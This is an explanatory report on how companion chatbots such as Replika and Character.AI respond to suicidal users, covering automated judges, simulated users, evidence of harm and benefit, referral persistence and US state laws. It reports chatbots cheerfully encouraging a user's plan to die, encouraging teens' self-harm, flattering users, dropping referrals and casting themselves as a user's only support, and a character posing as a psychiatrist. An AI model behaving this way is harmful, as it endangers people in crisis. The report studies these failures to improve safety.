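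The six experts consulted by the MIRROR-Eval team mostly agreed with the definitions in its rubric, which is good evidence that the rubric makes sense. But they did not check the labels that the judge, GPT-5.4, gave to the transcripts, so their agreement does not show that it applied the definitions correctly. Replika's most common flag at the planning stage was "substituting professional care", at 5.8 per conversation. Only four of the six experts had agreed with the original definition of that flag, though the team revised the rubric after their feedback.

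Some results suggest that this judge flags too much. A reply should get that flag only if it explicitly claims to replace professional care or actively discourages the user from seeking help, and it would be surprising if Replika did so almost six times in 20 replies. The judge also flagged GPT-5.5 an average of 2.5 times per ideation conversation for displacing human relationships, which seems inconsistent with its good results elsewhere. Over-flagging could inflate all the rates, but it is unlikely to explain a difference between one flag and 18. Bias towards OpenAI's own model cannot explain the ranking either, since Claude Sonnet 5 did better than GPT-5.5.

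Automated judges can be checked more thoroughly. In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) proposed an automated test of how chatbots respond to suicidal users. Bentley, Belli and colleagues then compared the test's judges with clinicians in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. Three clinicians independently graded each of 90 simulated conversations with general assistants. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the main judge and their consensus. However, the four judges tested gave the most harmful rating in only 77% to 85% of the cases where the clinicians' consensus did. These results cover one rubric and general assistants, so they don't show how accurate the judges used on Replika and Character.AI are.

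### How realistic are the simulated users?

Bentley and colleagues also asked the clinicians to rate the simulated users. The clinicians typically rated the way these users presented their problems as "mostly realistic", but the way they communicated as only "somewhat realistic". Their ratings of how openly a user disclosed suicidal thoughts matched the researchers' instructions only 36.5% of the time. A persona written to drop hints may therefore speak quite openly, or the reverse, which is a serious weakness in a test of whether apps notice indirect messages.

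Simulated users also resemble one another too closely. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared the questionnaire answers of patients played by 17 models with those of real people who had the same total scores. The real people's answers varied 1.5 to 11 times more. On most questionnaires, the simulated patients' answers put nearly every symptom at a middling level, whereas a real person usually has some symptoms and not others. Six or nine personas may therefore cover fewer kinds of user than their descriptions suggest, and running the same persona ten times does not add another kind.

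This also weakens one of the checks that Juneja and Lomidze made. They had their personas fill in standard questionnaires, and all scored in the clinical range or above the cutoff for their type. Both anxious personas scored 20 out of 21. But *The Average Patient* found that models overstate symptoms even when instructed not to portray severe illness. Models prompted to simulate mild depression had a median score of 12 on a common depression questionnaire, where the mild range is 5 to 9. A high score shows that a model's answers fit the illness it was assigned, but not that it writes messages like those of someone with that illness.

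The choice of personas can change a product's score as much as the choice of rubric. In Juneja and Lomidze's test, 26.6% of Replika's replies to personas with eating disorders were harmful, compared with 7.3% for anxious personas. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, describes a similar spread in a test of nine chatbots. Simulated users with psychosis or mania met the most concerning behaviour, and those with obsessive-compulsive disorder met the least. An average over personas is meaningful only if their mix resembles the app's users, and neither study of Replika includes a claim that it does.

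Researchers have several ways to make the simulation more lifelike. *The Average Patient* reports that giving the model a real person's symptom profile to put into words restored half to two thirds of the missing variation in interviews. Axios reports that Transluce made its simulated users more realistic by using anonymised patterns from real chats, which OpenAI and Anthropic provided. Companion app companies could supply the same kind of data. The company Mpathic uses trained psychologists instead of a model to play the user, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Psychologists cannot conduct 50,000 conversations, but they can probably drop hints and withhold information more convincingly than a model.

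## Judging harm to users and setting requirements for the apps

A harmful reply in a test injures nobody, because no real user receives it. To estimate injuries, researchers would also need to know how often people in crisis get such replies, what they do next, and what help they would have had without the app. The number of extra injuries is roughly:

*N* × *c* × *f* × (*h*₁ − *h*₀)

Here *N* is the number of users, *c* is the share who send a crisis message, and *f* is the share of those who get a harmful reply. *h*₁ is the chance that such a person comes to harm after the reply, and *h*₀ is the chance that they would have come to harm without the app. Tests estimate only *f*, and only for the messages that the researchers chose. If *h*₁ and *h*₀ are equal, harmful replies add no injuries. Helpful replies need the same calculation, but for them *h*₁ − *h*₀ can be negative, because a good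 reply may prevent an injury.

Researchers know little about the other terms. One of the few published figures for *c* is for ChatGPT, a general assistant. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of active users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. The same share of Replika's roughly 542,000 monthly users would be about 800 people, but the true number could be much higher because companion apps attract lonely people.

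Even less is known about what users do next. According to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, no researcher has followed young users over time to see how chatbots affect their suicide risk or whether they seek help. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) write in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* that nobody has shown that a general chatbot's score on a clinical test predicts what happens to high-risk users.

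Users differ widely in what help they would have without a chatbot. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* cites a finding that four in ten American teenagers with a recent major depressive episode received no mental health services. Some of them may have no other help. But most of the 202 adults whom Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed were already receiving clinical care, and the most common reason they gave for turning to AI was that they did not want to burden other people. An app that replaces a friend or therapist could leave such a person worse off, even if every reply is polite.

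### Evidence of harm

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, analysed 35,390 Replika excerpts that 10,149 users had posted on Reddit between March 2017 and March 2023. They classed 29.3% as containing harmful behaviour by the app. Self-harm and suicide accounted for 304 cases, or 2.9% of the harmful instances and under 1% of all excerpts. In one exchange, a user told Replika of a plan to die the next day, and it replied with cheerful encouragement.

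These cases show that real users have received the kinds of replies that testers record. They don't show how often this happens, because people post the chats they find shocking, funny or touching, and nobody knows how many crisis chats they kept private. Some users were testing the app, and some of the self-harm cases were role-play in which Replika pretended to hurt itself.

The labels are uncertain too. Two researchers read a random sample of 2,000 excerpts and found harmful behaviour in 454, or 22.7%. GPT-4o labelled the rest. Subtracting the researchers' counts from the totals gives a rate of about 29.7% for GPT-4o, so it probably labelled too many excerpts as harmful. Zhang and colleagues did not study what happened to the users afterwards.

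A survey avoids the problem of users choosing what to post. Hinduja and Patchin asked 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 about 13 kinds of harmful experience with chatbots. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) reports that 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts.

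It is unclear which teenagers these percentages describe. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* gives the survey's overall harm figure, 14.7%, as a share of chatbot users in one place and of all the teenagers surveyed in another. Gallagher (2026), in *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions*, treats it as a share of users. Since 60.2% of the sample had used a chatbot, 14.7% of users would be about 307 teenagers, or 8.8% of the sample. 14.7% of the whole sample would be about 510 teenagers, or 24% of users.

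The survey also covers chatbots in general, so it gives no rate for companion apps. Respondents had to decide what counted as encouragement, which could mean anything from explicit urging to a clumsy line in a role-play. Boys reported many of the harms more often than girls, and heterosexual teenagers more often than others. The researchers found the difference by sexual orientation counterintuitive, because earlier studies had found more online risk among LGBTQ+ youth. Some teenagers may have exaggerated for fun, a familiar problem in surveys of this age group. Still, if only one in ten of the reports of encouraged self-harm were accurate, that would be about 1.5% of the group in question, which would amount to many teenagers across the United States.

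Neither study shows that chatbots make people suicidal. Nagata and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not currently point to direct causation, and most of the studies they review measured chatbot use and mental health at the same time. One study that followed Chinese adolescents over time found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. This is some evidence that distress leads to heavy use more than heavy use leads to distress, though a study of average users could miss severe harm to a few.

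People at risk seem to get more bad replies. Varadarajan and colleagues found that participants who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year described more AI behaviour that could facilitate harm than other participants did. Chatbots may respond worse to these participants, or these participants may more often raise subjects on which a bad reply is dangerous.

### Evidence of benefit

The most cited evidence of benefit comes from *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty of them (3%) said, without being asked, that the app had stopped them from attempting suicide. The abstract describes the same 30 people as reporting that Replika "halted their suicidal ideation", which is a different claim because a person can decide against an attempt and still have suicidal thoughts.

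The sample favours satisfied users. Participants had to be adults who had used Replika for more than a month, which excluded people who quickly gave up on it, and the survey could not reach anyone who had died. Those who took part spent 40 to 60 minutes on the questions for a $20 gift card. The 30 volunteered the information, though, so a direct question might have produced more such reports. We also cannot tell whether the 30 were right about what stopped them. They could not know what they would have done without the app, and the study had no comparison group of similar students who did not use it.

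The authors' ties deserve attention, though they do not prove bias. 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?* reports that Bethanie Maples, the lead author, was also chief executive of an educational AI company. It also reports that Replika itself had invited a user to take part, and that Replika's founder used the findings to promote the app. Maples and colleagues stated in an *Author Correction* (2024) that a Stanford University seed grant funded the study.

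The results also describe an old version of Replika. Maples and colleagues collected their data in late 2021, when the app combined generative AI with scripts written by clinical psychologists and made an immediate referral when users typed certain words about suicide. In 2023 the company removed erotic role-play. 404 Media reports that some users felt so abandoned by their companions that the moderators of a Reddit forum posted crisis lines. A test that grades replies to crisis messages would not have detected this distress, because a change to the product caused it.

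Ajmani and colleagues provide more detail about why people turn to AI in a crisis. They collected 53 written accounts from American adults recruited through the website and newsletter of the charity Mental Health America. Respondents described using AI when they could not reach a professional or feared burdening someone. The accounts are good evidence of the needs that chatbots meet, but poor evidence of how often they meet them well, because the researchers asked for each person's most memorable experience and people who look for help on a charity's website may be unusually willing to seek it elsewhere.

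Users' approval is weak evidence that chatbots help them, just as the consumer disapproval recorded in the 2023 experiment is weak evidence of harm. AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) reports a 2025 survey in which 91.7% of young Americans who had sought mental health advice from chatbots found it helpful. The article adds that this figure may reflect chatbots' tendency to agree with users. Someone can find a conversation comforting and put off treatment because of it.

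The ratio of 304 excerpts to 30 students does not measure Replika's harm against its benefits, because one figure counts posts and the other counts people, and the two groups selected themselves in different ways. Together they do show that some users credit the app with keeping them alive and that others have received replies that could have endangered them. Banning the apps could therefore take away support that some users value, while leaving the apps as they are would expose users to a danger that developers could reduce.

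### What a good reply would do

One argument for immediate referral is that a chatbot can't sit with a person or check that they are safe, but a crisis line or a friend may be able to. Ajmani and colleagues cite evidence that the American 988 helpline reduces immediate risk, and the 16 mental health experts they interviewed considered human connection essential. A referral also has little downside, and when the software cannot determine how serious the danger is, waiting to find out may be the worst choice.

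A referral to a crisis line helps only if the user acts on it. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* cites interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis. None reported calling a crisis line that a chatbot had recommended, and some found the referral distressing. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, note that some people avoid helplines because they fear police involvement or being held in hospital against their will. They also argue that a chatbot may do harm by ending the conversation, because this abandons the user in a crisis.

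The people in most danger may be the least willing to accept a referral. Varadarajan and colleagues found that participants' desire for a chatbot to escalate a crisis fell as their problems became more severe. This fits what psychologists call help negation, in which people with worse symptoms are less inclined to seek help. Developers should therefore expect that users may refuse a referral.

In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 general-purpose models from eight companies in September 2026. A simulated user disclosed a passive wish to be dead, active suicidal thoughts or an intention to act. The user declined each referral the model gave, up to ten times, then changed the subject to medieval history and sent ten more messages.

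Every conversation included a referral, and 99.7% had one in the first reply. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help through an average of 9.94 refusals, compared with 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5. Eight of the 17 models stopped recommending it after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In all five product lines where the researchers tested two versions, the newer one stopped sooner.

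Persistence alone is not good care, however. After the change of subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of replies. The Claude models rarely repeated a referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply to a refusal. Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 2.0% asked what was stopping the user from getting it. Repeating the same phone number does not help someone who fears a hospital or someone who has no phone credit, and the two need different answers.

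The models that gave up soonest were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (correlation −0.80). This is worrying because training for ordinary people on how to respond to suicidal friends aims to connect the person with help, and a chatbot that takes on the role itself may make that connection less likely. The script may have strengthened the pattern, because in one refusal the user says the chatbot is the only one they can talk to, which encourages a model that responds sympathetically to accept the role.

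Nepal and colleagues tested no companion apps, only models without the instructions or safeguards that a consumer app adds. Their simulated user had no history and gave the same refusals however the model replied. They did not measure outcomes, so the right number of reminders remains unknown. On present evidence, the most defensible approach is for the chatbot to make a referral, continue the conversation, ask what makes help hard to accept, and suggest another person if the first suggestion fails. This would be a demanding standard for companion apps, which seldom made any referral in MIRROR-Eval's planning conversations.

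### What the law requires

De Freitas and Cohen wrote in 2024 that mental health chatbots, and "wellness" apps in particular, fall in a regulatory grey area in the United States, and that health regulators will never review most wellness apps that use generative AI. A company can thus avoid medical regulation by making no medical claims, even if its product ends up doing something close to medical work.

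New York and California have since regulated companion apps as a type of product. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. According to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, it covers AI that simulates a human relationship through sustained, personalised conversation. Under the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), an operator must make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation and expressions of self-harm, and must refer the user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

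Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required companion apps to refer users who express suicidal ideation to crisis services, as Nepal and colleagues note. Operators must also have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, operators must remind known minors at least every three hours that they are talking to AI and should take a break. Starting on 1 July 2027, operators must also file annual reports with the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. *SB243* lets people sue if a violation injures them.

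Outside researchers could check some of these duties with the methods they already use, but others depend on company records.

| Duty | State | Could an outside test check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refer a user who expresses suicidal ideation | Both | Yes, with direct and indirect crisis messages |
| Prevent suicide and self-harm content | California | Partly: a test can find failures but cannot rule them out |
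| Tell users that they are talking to AI | Both, with different rules | Yes |
| Remind known minors to take a break | California | Yes, with a long session on a minor's account |
| Measure suicidal ideation by evidence-based methods | California | No, this needs access to the company's methods |
| Report the number of referrals each year | California, from July 2027 | No, this needs the company's records |

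A failed test would not automatically prove a violation. New York requires reasonable efforts, so a company could miss some indirect messages and still comply. An app could also pass and still be unsafe. All 17 models in the study by Nepal and colleagues made a referral, so they would do well on a simple check of the main duty the two states share, even though many dropped the subject at the first refusal.

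The annual count of referrals will also be hard to interpret. The California report must include this count and the company's protocols, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. A high count could mean that an app detects crises well, raises many false alarms or has many users in distress. To tell these apart, regulators would need to know how many users were in crisis and how many of them the app missed. The requirement to measure suicidal ideation might help, but the Daily Journal points out that the law gives no guidance on suitable methods.

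Independent audits could have supplied some of this information. In 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed a version of the bill that required regular third-party audits and a public summary of their findings, but the enacted law requires neither.

By October 2026, New York and California required companion apps to detect crises and make referrals, but neither state's law prescribed a test, a rubric or a maximum failure rate. When the MIRROR-Eval team wrote that month that no mandatory standards exist, it was therefore correct about testing standards but too broad about legal duties. Saltz and Leibowicz found that AI companies have not agreed on what an appropriate reply is, so legislators who wanted to set a pass mark would have no settled standard to copy.

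By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed chatbot laws, many modelled on California's, according to Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (2026) in *AI Chatbots: Companionship & Minors*. The commission warns that attorneys general often lack the resources to enforce such laws, and that companies or users may challenge them on free-speech grounds. It also recommends that laws cover every chatbot, and Grok's poor results in MIRROR-Eval support this. A law limited to companion apps is easier to write but may miss products like Grok.

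Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026, when the commission reported, although the House had approved a bill that would require chatbots to offer crisis resources to minors. Another bill, the SAFE BOTs Act, would order a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health. The study could supply the evidence researchers lack on outcomes, but the bill would also block state laws on the same matters.

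### The Character.AI cases

Courts, like researchers, have difficulty establishing whether an app caused harm. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, alleging that its app contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed a romantic relationship with one of its characters. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the suit proceed without deciding whether her claims were true. She and several other families agreed to settle with Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, in January 2026, so no jury decided what part, if any, the app had played in her son's death.

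State governments have made other kinds of claims. According to the Virginia commission, Kentucky filed a suit in January 2026 alleging that Character.AI uses deceptive and addictive design to hook minors. Pennsylvania sued in May over a character that presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry. These are also allegations, but Pennsylvania's is much easier to test than a claim about what caused a death, because an investigator can ask the character whether it is a doctor.
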